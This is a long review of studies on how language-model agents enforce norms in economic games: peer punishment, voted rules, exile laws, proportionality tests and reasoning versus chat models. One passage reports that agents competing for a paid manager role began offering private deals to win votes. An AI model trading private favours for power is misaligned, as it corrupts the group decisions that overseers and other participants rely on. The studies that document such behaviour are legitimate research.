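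The paper's text and parameter table are also inconsistent about the programmed agents. The text describes altruistic agents as punishing more than selfish ones, but the table gives altruists a punishing probability of 0 to 0.1 and selfish agents 0.4 to 0.5. The two rows are probably swapped, but if the simulations used those values, the "selfish" groups did most of the punishing. Altruistic groups lasted longer where fish regrew slowly, and selfish groups lasted longer where fish regrew fast, but nobody can tell how much of that came from fishing and how much from punishing without checking the code. The language-model agents avoid this problem because the sentences they started from, such as "Preserve the lake for future generations", don't mention punishing.

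The same table sets the cost of punishing to 0, although the method describes a personal cost. If punishing was free, there was no second-order free-riding to overcome. The strategy that programmed agents copy includes effort, monitoring and a preferred catch limit, but not the probability of punishing, so willingness to punish could not spread by imitation.

Enforcing a limit also fails to protect the lake if the limit is too high. If the lake can hold 300 fish, ten agents can take at most 45 per round indefinitely at the faster growth rate, or 4.5 each. At the slower rate, they can take 1.5 each. The altruists initially preferred limits between 4 and 8, and the selfish agents preferred limits between 10 and 14. Agents can obey the voted limit and still empty the lake until that limit falls far enough.

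Each game with language models lasted up to 50 rounds but ended as soon as one villager starved, so fishing too little could also end it. Where fish regrew quickly, DeepSeek-R1 often reached round 50, while Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o typically lasted about 30 rounds. The choice of model explained 28 percent of the variation in survival in these games, compared with 2 percent for the share of altruists. Where fish regrew slowly, these three models lasted longer if they started out altruistic, while games with smaller models ended early either way.

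DeepSeek-R1's policies also became stricter. Its agents cut the recommended effort from 1.0 to 0.6 within ten rounds, and by round 50 they called for a "strict effort range of 0.6-0.65 with penalties". GPT-4o's published policies only encouraged restraint.

Voting helped more than imitation. Averaged across three models, groups lasted 16.2 rounds with neither a shared policy nor information about richer peers, 17.6 with only the information, and 27.1 with only a policy they voted on. Groups that started with selfish attitudes lasted 38.2 rounds when they could vote but not learn from peers, perhaps because they couldn't copy the agents who overfish, who do best early in the game. Voting helped GPT-4o less than the other models. Its groups lasted only 16.7 rounds with voting alone, compared with an average of 32.3 for the other two.

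### Votes and outside search compared

In May 2026, Niranjani and colleagues compared voting with a search program, using six agents running on GPT-OSS-120B. Both methods began with no rules. In the voting groups, each agent could propose up to two changes every ten rounds, and the agents decided by majority vote without debate. In the search, a language model wrote variations on a set of rules, a simulation scored each version, and the better versions became the basis for new ones. *Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2026) had introduced this search method, in which each rule has a name, an instruction and a priority.

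For the public-goods game, the search produced three rules. Agents must contribute all 10 tokens every round, spend one token (the maximum per round) to punish a player who contributed less in the previous round, and announce that they will contribute fully. The voting groups wrote rules for minimum contributions, redistribution and relief funds.

The study reports that agents in 30 voting runs never proposed costly punishment, and infers that self-governing groups are reluctant to punish their own members. But agents could pay to reduce another's wealth in only ten of those runs, the public-goods games. Another ten took place in a grid world where agents could attack and steal, which could have served as a deterrent. The last ten were a trading game with no such action. The ten public-goods runs are also a small sample. If each had a one-in-four chance of producing a punishment rule, there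 would still be about a 6 percent chance that none of them did.

The two methods also started with different information. The search program's prompt listed the punishment action and what an agent gave up to use it, and the evaluator was told to judge whether rules used punishment strategically. In the other method, the prompt for proposing rules did not list the agents' possible actions, although the agents had read about punishment while playing.

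In 29 of the 30 runs, the final rules the agents voted for included penalties, such as a 5 percent deduction for contributing too little. The rules were worded as if the system would collect the fines, but nothing in the simulation did, and no member had to pay for or carry out the penalties.

### Punishing without a rule

The study gives a conflict score of 0 for every public-goods run, which would mean that nobody punished anyone. Its other published figures contradict this. The overall score is

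0.5 × productivity + 0.3 × survival − 0.2 × conflict

where survival is always one third, and conflict is the share of the group's 2,400 tokens spent on punishment. One run without rules, at a multiplier of 1, had a productivity of 0.643. With no conflict its score would be 0.4215, but the published score is 0.416. The difference implies about 66 punishment tokens.

Calculating from the group's wealth gives nearly the same answer. At a multiplier of 1, contributions neither create nor destroy tokens, so productivity without punishment should be 0.75, because four of the six players drop out during the game. The group fell 257 tokens short of that level. Each punishment token destroys four tokens, so about 64 punishment tokens would explain the shortfall.

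The next table applies the method to the average of ten runs in each condition. The last three columns are estimates from the published scores.

| Multiplier | Rules | Score | Earnings per player per round | Contribution (of 10) | Punishment tokens per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | none | 0.332 | 9.5 | 1.3 | 55 |
| 1.5 | voted | 0.380 | 11.3 | 3.4 | 20 |
| 1.5 | evolved | 0.470 | 14.8 | 9.6 | about 0 |
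| 0.75 | none | 0.513 | 8.4 | 0.1 | 72 |
| 0.75 | voted | 0.536 | 8.8 | 3.5 | 16 |
| 0.75 | evolved | 0.477 | 7.5 | 9.8 | about 0 |

Agents punished each other even without a punishment rule, so reluctance to punish cannot fully explain why voters wrote no such rule. Agents with a punishment rule hardly ever punished, because nearly all of them obeyed the instruction to contribute. Some of the punishment may not have been aimed at free-riders. The game eliminated the poorest player every ten rounds, so an agent close to last place could save itself by making a rival poorer.

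The evolved rules' advantage at 1.5 is also weak evidence about the effect of punishment, because Niranjani and colleagues did not test the instruction to contribute without the threat of punishment. The instruction alone might have worked just as well.

### A rule that outlives its purpose

The search produced rules for a multiplier of 1.5. Niranjani and colleagues then kept those rules but lowered the multiplier to 0.75. Six players who each contribute 10 tokens now get back 7.5 each, so all of them would do better to keep their tokens. The agents could see the new multiplier but still contributed almost everything. The evolved rules fell from the best of the three conditions to the worst, scoring 0.477 against 0.536 for voted rules.

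The punishment rule makes this mistake hard to correct. Suppose one agent notices that the pool is losing tokens and contributes nothing. It keeps its 10 tokens and receives 6.25 from the pool. If the other five follow the rule, each spends a token to punish it, and together they take away 15 of its tokens. The agent is left with 1.25 instead of the 7.5 it would have had by contributing.

The score partly hides the damage because it measures wealth relative to what agents would earn by contributing fully at the same multiplier. The evolved rules therefore score almost the same at a multiplier of 0.75 as at 1.5, although earnings fall by half. A builder should compare actual earnings with what agents would earn if they did nothing.

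Niranjani and colleagues say that voting adapted the rules to the new incentives. The estimates above don't support this, since voting groups contributed about 3.5 tokens at both multipliers. At the 0.75 multiplier, groups without rules contributed almost nothing, which was the right choice, but lost 1.6 tokens per player per round to punishment. Voting groups did better because they punished less.

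People can also enforce harmful norms by punishing one another. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017) reports a game in which contributing harmed both the contributor and the group. Players contributed more when they could punish one another, so the group earned less. In a second experiment, most participants considered it socially inappropriate to keep the money, whether or not punishment was available, although keeping it was better for everyone.

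*Constitutional Arms Races in the Public Goods Game* (Kumar, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested evolved rules against an opponent that adapts. One team started with rules to contribute and punish free-riders, and the other with rules to free-ride and deceive. After both sets of rules had evolved, the teams scored about 0.78 each, close to the maximum of 0.8, at multipliers from 1.2 to 3.0. Each result comes from a single run, and none used a multiplier below 1.

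The free-riders may have reformed because their own score rewarded use of the pool and penalized free-riding within the team, rather than because they were punished. A search can also make punishment serve a different goal if its designer sets one. In another run, Kumar and colleagues rewarded the second team only for lowering its opponents' score. That team started with rules to contribute nothing and punish only cooperators, and it held the cooperative team to about 0.2.

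An enforcement rule should therefore state the condition that justifies it. In this game, the condition would be that each contributed token returns more than one token to the group. The system should check this condition every round and suspend punishment when it is not met. If software can't measure the condition, the rule should expire on a fixed date unless someone renews it. Niranjani and colleagues propose starting with evolved rules and letting agents amend them by vote, but have not tested this.

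### Votes on penalties that take effect

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026), five agents share a fishery and write laws as short computer programs. These laws can limit catches, fine agents, move money between them or exile a member. Software tests each proposal and shows voters a preview of its effects. If a majority approves, the law runs automatically every round, so no agent has to use its own resources to enforce it. Rehm tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini.

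These agents had no trouble proposing harsh measures, but they rarely passed them.

| Type of law | Share of 2,171 proposals (%) | Share of these that passed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Catch limit | 46.6 | 35.4 |
| Welfare payment | 29.5 | 23.4 |
| Exile, with the victim named in the preview | 16.9 | 1.6 |
| Exile, not yet triggered | 4.5 | 7.1 |

In the harshest version, the lake's sustainable yield falls to 28 units per round and each agent needs 7, so the lake can feed only four of the five agents. Agents still voted down most exile laws, and only one of 40 groups finished without anyone starving. When Rehm let one agent enact laws alone, every exile law passed, but the number of groups without starvation rose only to six, an increase that could be due to chance.

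Presentation changed the votes more than the content did. Rehm gave the same models two versions of one exile law. The version with immediate removal and a preview naming the victim passed 8 percent of the time, while the version with later removal and a preview showing no effects passed 55 percent of the time. The gap remained even when voters saw the full code. Self-interest also affected the votes. Agents running on Qwen 3.5 122B approved their own exile laws 85 percent of the time when the preview named another agent, and 3 percent when it named the agent voting.

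Exile in this game is mostly a response to a shortage, so agents might vote differently on a fine for breaking a rule. Still, the results suggest that a group can approve a penalty in the abstract that it would reject if it saw who would be punished. A preview should therefore apply the proposed rule to the last few rounds and list every agent it would have punished.

When agents vote for an enforcer instead of a rule, they may rarely replace the incumbent. In the manager experiments by Seyedin and colleagues, agents could elect a new manager every five rounds, and the incumbent could vote for itself. Groups whose agents all ran on the same model never replaced their manager in 27 elections, and mixed groups did so in 8.3 percent of theirs. When the job paid 5 tokens per round, agents on three models that had never made private deals began to offer them.

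A fair test of whether agents would choose peer punishment has to put it on the ballot. One task in *M3-BENCH* (2026), a benchmark of social behavior, does this by having five agents vote on a minimum contribution of 0, 2 or 4 tokens, and on whether each token spent on punishment takes 0, 1 or 2 from the target. A builder who lets agents write their own rules can copy this design and state on the ballot the price of each penalty and which agent must carry it out.

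## Checking that punishment is proportionate

Even when a rule identifies the right offenders, the agent enforcing it can do harm by treating a one-hour shortfall like a twenty-hour one. A proportionate enforcer punishes larger wrongs more heavily and weighs what it must give up to punish against the size of the wrong. The cleanest test is a one-shot game in which the agent is a third party, because it then has no reason to punish out of revenge or self-interest.

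### Sixty rounds and one penalty

Liu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Outraged AI*, ran such a test with 4,068 model agents and 1,159 people, who made 796,100 decisions. Two players earn 30 points together, and one of them, the dictator, splits the points. The split is either equal or favors the dictator by 16:14, 17:13, 18:12, 19:11 or 20:10. An observer with 10 points sees the split and either accepts it or punishes the dictator. To punish, the observer gives up a set number of points, from 0 to 9. Punishing reduces the dictator's earnings to zero and leaves the other player's share unchanged. Each of the six splits is combined with each of the ten set amounts, which makes 60 rounds, each with a new pair of players.

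In the main study, 1,017 Chinese-speaking adults played all 60 rounds. Each point was worth 0.01 yuan, so even the highest price was less than a tenth of a yuan. For each person, the researchers built one agent on each of four models: GPT-3.5 Turbo, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. The prompt gave the agent that person's age, gender and scores on five questionnaires, including one that measured sensitivity to injustice. After seeing the split and again after choosing, people and agents rated how pleasant and how intense their emotions were on scales from −100 to 100.

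### A jump at the first point

People punished more often as the split became more unequal, and less often as the price of punishing rose. The models' punishment rate jumped when the split went from 15:15 to 16:14, then stayed high up to 20:10. The models therefore punished dictators who kept one point more than half at a similar rate to those who kept five points more than half.

The price of punishing influenced the models less than it influenced people. In an analysis of what best predicted each choice, price accounted for 31 percent of the prediction for people and between 11 and 28 percent for the models. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, responded to price more than DeepSeek-V3 did. GPT-3.5 Turbo punished more often when punishing was more expensive.

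Liu and colleagues compare overall harshness using odds, the chance of punishing divided by the chance of accepting. An odds ratio of 10 means a model's odds of punishing are ten times the human odds. The ratio comes from a regression coefficient B and should equal e^B.

| Model | Coefficient | Published odds ratio | Ratio implied by the coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 2.46 | 11.7 | 11.7 |
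| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.55 | 34.8 | 34.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.80 | 44.9 | 44.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.33 | 8.4 | about 91 million |

Three of the ratios match their coefficients, but DeepSeek-V3's does not. It is the mildest of the four models by its published ratio but by far the harshest by its coefficient. *Outraged AI* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the December version of the same paper, repeats both numbers. A ratio of 8.4 would require a coefficient of 2.13, far below the published confidence interval of 17.61 to 19.04.

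The coefficient isn't a usable measure of harshness either. Estimates that large usually arise when a group makes the same choice almost every time under some conditions, so the data barely limit how high the estimate can go. Reporting the raw percentage of cases punished at each split and price would avoid this problem.

### How often and how much

The observer in this game decides whether to punish but not how severely. Liu and colleagues describe the models' punishment as more severe than people's, but the experiment shows only that it was more frequent. Because the penalty is fixed, it is least proportionate for the smallest wrongs.

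| Split | Extra points kept | Points lost if punished | Loss per extra point | Chance of punishment that deters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16:14 | 1 | 16 | 16.0 | 6% |
| 17:13 | 2 | 17 | 8.5 | 12% |
| 18:12 | 3 | 18 | 6.0 | 17% |
| 19:11 | 4 | 19 | 4.8 | 21% |
| 20:10 | 5 | 20 | 4.0 | 25% |

The last column is calculated for a dictator who cares only about average earnings and never loses points for an equal split. If the dictator keeps k extra points and is punished with probability p, the expected earnings are (1 − p)(15 + k). Keeping the extra points no longer raises expected earnings once p reaches k / (15 + k). A one-in-four chance of punishment is enough to deter even the most unequal split, so near-certain punishment is at least four times as likely as it needs to be.

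Observers could not choose how many points to take, so they could make punishment proportionate only by punishing small wrongs rarely. The experiment cannot show whether the same models would take 1 point for a 16:14 split and 5 for a 20:10 split if given the choice.

*Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (Chan, Riché and Clifton, 2023) presents a simple test of how severely a model punishes. In each scenario, someone has broken an agreement or harmed another person without justification, and the model chooses a penalty that is too lenient, proportionate or too harsh. The reasoning is that a lenient penalty may fail to deter, while a harsh one does more damage than is needed to secure future compliance.

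In one example, a ruler punishes a knight who broke an oath to her, so the punisher is the injured party. A builder would have to rewrite such cases so that a third party does the punishing, and then have people check them, because crowdworkers rejected about a quarter of the punishment scenarios that a language model had written.

### Newer models on the same task

In *Are LLMs Socially Adaptive?*, Lei, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the same task with ten models and what appear to be the same 1,017 people. The table gives the percentage of all 60 rounds in which the models and people punished.

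| | Punished (%) |
|---|---|
| People | 35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 33 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 36 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | 58 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 79 |
| Qwen3-235B Instruct | 83 |

Ten of the 60 rounds have an equal split, so an observer that punished every unequal split at any price, and never an equal one, would punish in 83.3 percent of rounds. Qwen3-235B Instruct came close to this, punishing in 82.7 percent. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 punished less than people did, so excessive harshness is not a general trait of language models.

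GPT-5 comes within about 2 percentage points of the human average, but that doesn't make it proportionate. At least three different rules produce an average of about a third:

- Punish every unequal split if the price is 3 points or less (20 rounds, 33 percent).
- Punish 19:11 and 20:10 at any price (20 rounds, 33 percent).
- Punish 18:12 or worse if the price is 6 points or less (21 rounds, 35 percent).

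The first rule does not depend on how unequal the split is, and the second does not depend on the price. Only the results for each combination of split and price can distinguish these rules.

The sample prompts also include some of the judgments the model would otherwise have to make. One describes a 19:11 split as "unfair" and a price of 3 as "Low", and another describes a price of 6 as "High". A model could follow the first rule just by reading the label.

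The averages allow a rough check of DeepSeek-V3's odds ratio. Assuming nobody punished equal splits, they imply that DeepSeek-V3 punished 86 percent of unequal ones and people punished 42 percent, an odds ratio of about 8. The published 8.4 may therefore be more accurate than the coefficient. But the same calculation gives only 27 for DeepSeek-R1, well below its published 44.9.

Lei and colleagues argue that moderately capable models punish too much and that the most capable ones show restraint. Their evidence is a rank correlation of −0.56 between punishment and scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions. With ten models, the correlation is not statistically significant by the usual two-sided test.

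Two of the scores are also doubtful. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has the same text-only score as GPT-5, but its full-test score is only about half as high. Using its full-test score would weaken the correlation to about −0.28. The results list DeepSeek-V3 as V3.2, but the appendix gives the March 2025 version, so its capability score may belong to a different model.

### Asking about emotion first

Liu and colleagues reran the task without the emotion questions to test whether reporting emotions affects punishment. Asking about emotions increased punishment in people and in all four models. The table gives one odds ratio for each group, calculated by combining the published coefficients, and shows how that ratio would change a punishment rate of 50 percent.

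| | Odds ratio from asking | A rate of 50% becomes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 2.0 | 66% |
| o3-mini | 2.1 | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.5 | 85% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 10.8 | 92% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 169 | 99% |

The models and people are less comparable than they appear in the table, because the 76 people in this experiment saw much more unequal splits. The recipient got between 10 and 23 percent of the money in those splits, compared with between 33 and 47 percent in the models' unequal splits.

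Another 66 people solved arithmetic problems on the same grid instead of rating their emotions, and their punishment did not change, so the extra step alone doesn't explain the effect in people. The main results include no such control for the models, which might punish more after writing anything about the split.

Emotion reports also predicted choices more closely in three of the models than in people. The correlation between pleasantness and punishment, with price held constant, was −0.73 for o3-mini, −0.62 for DeepSeek-R1, −0.44 for DeepSeek-V3 and −0.19 for people. Liu and colleagues suggest that the models' decisions may arise from an intermediate emotional state.

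However, a reported emotion is a number that the model writes, and models tend to keep later text consistent with earlier text. Once an agent has rated a split at −60, punishing is consistent with that rating. The experiment shows that asking for the rating changes behavior, but not that the agent feels anything. A builder could test whether the written number is enough to produce the effect by inserting ratings into the transcript and checking whether agents punish more after a −60 than after a −10.

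A model's choices can also differ from what it reports. Harvard's Ash Center describes a study in which leading models reported feeling conflicted about ethical trade-offs but still made sweeping choices.

Emotion in the description of an act can also change how models judge it. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added emotion to accounts of moral situations. Negative emotions made models judge the acts less acceptable and positive ones more acceptable, sometimes enough to reverse the verdict. They found no such systematic shift in people. An angry complaint could therefore bring a harsher penalty than a calm one about the same act, which is a reason to give the enforcer the system's record instead of the victim's message.

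### Punishing in front of an audience

One theory is that people pay to punish strangers because doing so makes the punisher look trustworthy. Jordan and colleagues found support for this in a 2016 experiment with people. *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models of Social Norm Enforcement* (Cross, Haber and Yamins, 2025) repeated the experiment with agents running on GPT-4o.

In the first stage, a player with $10 gives nothing to a partner, and an observer may pay $2 to take $6 from that player. In the second stage, a new player who knows what the observer did decides how much money to send the observer. The experimenter triples that amount, and the observer decides how much to return. The table gives the average percentages.

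| | People | GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|
| Sent to punishers | 62 | 50 |
| Sent to non-punishers | 45 | 41 |
| Returned by punishers | 45 | 55 |
| Returned by non-punishers | 37 | 45 |

Agents trusted punishers more, and punishers did return more. The coefficient for the effect on trust was 9.00 percentage points for agents and 16.46 for people. But the amounts that agents sent varied much less, so relative to that variation the effect was larger for agents, at about 0.63 standard deviations against 0.44 for people. When agents were not asked to consider what kind of person their partner was, their coefficient fell to 0.49 percentage points.

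When Cross and colleagues then told observers that nobody in the second stage would learn of their decision, the share who punished fell from 64.8 to 48.9 percent. The researchers interpret the remaining punishment as a sign of intrinsic moral motivation. Another possible explanation is that the prompt had each agent describe its approach to trust and fairness, which may have committed it to acting fairly.

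The offense was always giving nothing and the price was always $2, so the experiment can't show whether punishment is proportionate. It does show that an audience can increase punishment for the same offense. A builder who publishes the names of punishers should check whether this makes agents punish minor offenses more often.

### When people expect nobody to act

People often see a wrong and do nothing. *Beyond Right and Wrong* (Rai, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models anticipate this. 871 people read short accounts of everyday norm violations, drawn from a set of 450, and predicted how different observers would react. Six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, made the same predictions without being given personas.

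People expected family and close friends to do nothing in 22 percent of cases, acquaintances in 38 percent and strangers in 60 percent. They expected direct confrontation from family and close friends in 35 percent of cases and from strangers in 8 percent. Yet anger, contempt and disgust made up a larger share of the emotions they expected from strangers (65 percent) than from family and close friends (47 percent). Strangers may disapprove strongly but think it isn't their place to intervene.

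The models predicted too many sanctions, most often gossip and verbal confrontation. As the predicted emotion grew stronger, people's estimates of enforcement rose gradually, while several models were almost certain of enforcement even when the emotion was moderate. This resembles the close link between emotion and punishment in the dictator game.

The models' average F1 score, which combines missed sanctions and false alarms and is 1 for perfect predictions, fell to 0.48 for strangers. Part of that drop occurred because sanctions are rarer for strangers, which lowers the score even for a model that always predicts a sanction. The commercial models predicted inaction more often for strangers, but not often enough.

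The models were predicting what other people would do, not deciding whether to give something up to punish someone. Rai and colleagues also note that people themselves may overestimate how often others punish. Still, a third-party enforcer is usually in the position of a stranger. People expect strangers to intervene least, and the models' predictions were worst for them. Other agents that rely on these predictions may also expect punishment that does not happen.

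### Why the same models punish less in other games

Agents that punish readily in these tests often seem reluctant to punish elsewhere. In the public-goods games of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, every model rewarded more than it punished, and the voting groups of Niranjani and colleagues never proposed costly punishment. GPT-4o, o3-mini and DeepSeek-V3 took part in both kinds of test, so the choice of model cannot explain the difference. However, some small models punished heavily in some repeated games, and they often punished the wrong targets.

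One-shot play is a weak explanation, because a selfish agent has even less reason to punish someone it will never meet again. Agents in the repeated games also had little reason to hold back for fear of revenge, since Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues reshuffled the identifiers every round, and Teo told agents that targets would not know who had punished them. Lei and colleagues' one-shot rounds were not fully separate either. Each agent's memory carried over from one round to the next, so an early decision to punish could become a habit.

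Personas don't explain the difference between the results. In the experiment by Cross and colleagues, every GPT-4o agent without a persona punished, compared with about two thirds of those with one. The agents in the public-goods games had no personas, so on this evidence they should have been harsher.

The contents of a persona can still matter. In *Investigating Prosocial Behavior Theory in LLM Agents under Policy-Induced Inequities* (2025), a DeepSeek-V3 agent paid $5 to punish an 18:12 split and cited its "high moral identity" as a reason.

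The wording of the task is the better-supported explanation, because the emotion questions changed how agents punished while the payoffs stayed the same. Labels such as "unfair" identify the wrong for the agent, and "accept" can sound like approval of it. In a public-goods game, agents see only a list of contributions and must decide what counts as too little, and if everyone gives half, no contribution stands out.

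The available actions probably matter too. An observer who disapproves of a split in the dictator game can only punish, because the rules don't allow compensating the recipient or rewarding a fair dictator. In the public-goods games, agents could express approval of contributors instead, and they usually did.

None of these experiments added or removed a reward option while keeping everything else the same. A builder can test the effect of that option by presenting the same 16:14 split twice, once with the original two choices and once with a third choice, which is to give up as many points as punishing takes in order to give the recipient points. If agents punish much less when they have the third choice, much of the apparent harshness came from the lack of an alternative.

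### A test grid

For the agents that share computing time, the enforcer should be able to choose the size of the penalty in hours, and the builder needs a target to compare that penalty with. If an agent gains 10 hours by withholding and the enforcer detects half of such cases, a penalty of slightly more than 20 hours is enough to deter it, and 60 hours would be excessive.

| What to vary | Settings | What a proportionate enforcer does |
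|---|---|---|
| Size of the wrong | 0, 1, 5, 10 and 20 hours withheld | Imposes no penalty at 0 and larger penalties for larger wrongs |
| Price of punishing | 0, 1, 3 and 6 hours | Pays a high price only for serious wrongs |
| Available actions | Accept or punish; also compensate the victim | Ranks the wrongs in the same order |
| Wording | Numbers only; "unfair" added; an angry complaint; an emotion question first | Changes the penalty very little |
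| Audience | Decision public or private | Changes the penalty very little |
| Memory | New conversation for each case; all cases in one conversation | Gives the same penalty for the same wrong |

The first two rows need to be fully combined, which makes 20 cases, or 2,000 decisions with 100 variants of each. The other rows can be tested one at a time on a few of those cases, such as 1 and 20 hours withheld at prices of 1 and 6. For each case, the builder should record how often the enforcer punishes and how many hours it takes away, because a single average would not distinguish frequent small penalties from rare large ones.

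## Choosing the model that will enforce

In the same situation and at the same price for punishing, some models punish nearly every violation and others leave many unpunished. A builder often has to choose between a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and a chat model, which answers directly. Researchers disagree about whether reasoning makes models less willing to enforce rules in general, or only when enforcement brings the model no net gain.

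### Evidence that reasoning weakens enforcement

In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) first tested a single chat model, GPT-4o, in a one-round public-goods game. Each of four players has 100 points and either contributes them all or keeps them. The experimenter doubles the contributions and divides them equally, so a contributor gets back only 50 of its own 100 points. The prompt sets no goal and describes future interaction as uncertain.

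GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials when it answered directly. The rate fell by about 60 percent when the model had to write out five or six reasoning steps first, and it was 33 percent with 15 steps. Asking the model to reflect on its first answer and respond again lowered the rate to about 40 percent.

In one trial with five steps, GPT-4o ended its reasoning by considering uncertainty and "maximizing self-interest", although the prompt contained no instruction to maximize its own points. Reasoning may therefore have lowered contributions partly by introducing a selfish goal, rather than by helping the model pursue a goal it already had.

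Li and Shirado then compared reasoning and non-reasoning versions from five model families in six games, with 100 trials of each game. Three games measured giving: the public-goods game, a prisoner's dilemma and a dictator game, in which the model decides how much of its 100 points to share. The other three measured punishment. In the ultimatum game, the model states the smallest offer it would accept from a partner who has 100 points, and a lower offer leaves both with nothing.

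The other two punishment games offer the same choice, which is to pay 6 points to remove 30 from someone else or to do nothing:

- In the second-party game, the model and a partner each start with 100 points and can give each other 50, which the experimenter doubles. The model gives and the partner doesn't, so the model has 50 points and the partner has 200. Punishing leaves them with 44 and 170.
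- In the third-party game, everyone starts with 100 points. B takes points from C, which gains B 30 and costs C 50. Punishing leaves the model with 94 points and B with 100, while C stays at 50.

The penalty cancels B's whole gain in the third-party game. In the second-party game, it removes only 30 of the 50 points that the partner saved by not giving.

The table shows the percentage of trials in which each model gave or punished. Each cell lists the non-reasoning version first and the reasoning version second.

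| Family | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Second-party punishment | Third-party punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95, 16 | 96, 20 | 13, 4 | 98, 59 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 96, 3 | 100, 2 | 100, 74 | 100, 81 |
| DeepSeek-V3, R1 | 3, 0 | 23, 0 | 90, 79 | 95, 100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100, 96 | 99, 93 | 92, 74 | 97, 100 |
| Qwen3-30B | 100, 0 | 64, 0 | 96, 57 | 100, 59 |

The reasoning versions gave less in every family, though the difference was small for Claude. They also punished less when they were the victims. As third parties, they punished less in only three families and slightly more in the other two. In the ultimatum game, reasoning raised DeepSeek's smallest acceptable offer from 10 to 22 points and Claude's from 20 to 22, while the other three families accepted lower offers. The general conclusion that reasoning reduces norm enforcement is therefore weakest for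 third parties, and an enforcer is usually a third party.

How willing a model is to give is also a poor guide to how willing it is to punish. DeepSeek-R1 never contributed to the pool but punished B in every third-party trial, so it might enforce a rule it would not follow itself.

Li and Shirado always listed giving or punishing as Option A, so any preference for the first option would make a model look both more generous and more punitive. Such a preference can't explain all the results, since GPT-4o chose Option A in 98 third-party trials but only 13 second-party ones. It could still have inflated some of the rates near 100 percent.

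### Groups that mix the two kinds of model

Li and Shirado also had groups of four agents play the public-goods game for ten rounds. They ran each possible mix of GPT-4o and o1 agents 100 times. Agents saw what the others had chosen and earned but did not know how many rounds remained.

Groups of four GPT-4o agents gained 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 agents gained 740. Each contribution creates 100 new points for the group, so the GPT-4o groups contributed in about 98 percent of their 40 decisions and the o1 groups in about 18.5 percent. Every o1 agent that replaced a GPT-4o agent lowered the group's gain.

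In evenly mixed groups, contributions started at 57.5 percent and fell below 50. The o1 agents contributed a little more over time, but the GPT-4o agents cut their contributions by more than o1 raised its own. At first, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, but agents did best in groups without any o1.

A builder who tests a model only with copies of itself would miss this effect. But agents in these groups couldn't punish individual members, so the experiment doesn't show how reasoning models enforce rules over time.

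### The reply from ALIGN

Zhu and colleagues argue that reasoning models respond more to incentives, rather than being less cooperative in general. The table below gives their average donation-game results for the four models they class as reasoning models and the four they class as chat models. The last two columns show DeepSeek-V3.1 with its thinking mode on and off, which is the closest comparison because the underlying model is the same. Figures are percentages of decisions in which donors helped.

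| Condition | Does helping pay? | Reasoning | Chat | DeepSeek, thinking on | DeepSeek, thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No gossip, no stated end | no | 0 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip, stated end | no | 1 | 38 | 0 | 0 |
| Gossip, no stated end, γ = 0.1 | no | 14 | 50 | 0 | 27 |
| Gossip, no stated end, γ = 0.99 | yes | 85 | 87 | 100 | 94 |

Chat and reasoning models helped about equally often when reputation made helping worthwhile. When it didn't, the reasoning models mostly stopped, while some chat models kept helping. With a stated end, GPT-4o Mini and LLaMA 4 Maverick were the only chat models that helped. The two DeepSeek modes differed clearly only when the agents were told to place little weight on the future.

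Two of the four models classed as reasoning models, Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct, are versions that answer without a long thinking phase. Counting them as chat models would strengthen the support for the reply. The two remaining reasoning models helped in 99 percent of decisions when helping was in their interest, compared with about 82 percent for the other six models.

The two kinds of model also gossiped differently about donors that refused to help. Reasoning models mostly criticized them, while chat models mostly made neutral comments. Zhu and colleagues interpret the criticism as a more active attempt to deter refusals.

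### Does the reply apply to penalties that cost something?

In ALIGN, an agent loses nothing by penalizing a free-rider. In Li and Shirado's third-party game, the model gives up 6 points to punish, with no clear prospect of getting them back. An agent that punishes only when it benefits would refuse, as o1 did in 41 of 100 trials.

The two findings are therefore compatible. If Zhu and colleagues are right, reasoning models refuse to punish because they don't benefit from it, not because they are indifferent to incentives or unable to cooperate. But this doesn't help a builder whose system depends on agents punishing even when doing so leaves them worse off.

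Some results also don't fit the idea that reasoning models follow incentives. In the ten-round game, four agents that all contribute earn 200 points each per round. An agent that keeps its points earns 250 once, then 100 per round if the others stop contributing. So contributing is worthwhile if the chance of another round is at least one third. Agents learned from the prompt after each round that they would play again with the same group, but groups of o1 agents still contributed only about a fifth of the time. This shows that a reasoning model may not find the better outcome without the hints in ALIGN's prompts, though o1 didn't necessarily miscalculate, because universal free-riding is also an equilibrium.

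The public-goods experiments of Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the reply, since o1-mini contributed least when contributing cost least. They also give some evidence against a simple link between reasoning and weak enforcement. When o3-mini reasoned for longer, it contributed more and punished more often relative to how often it rewarded, though the longest setting had only one run.

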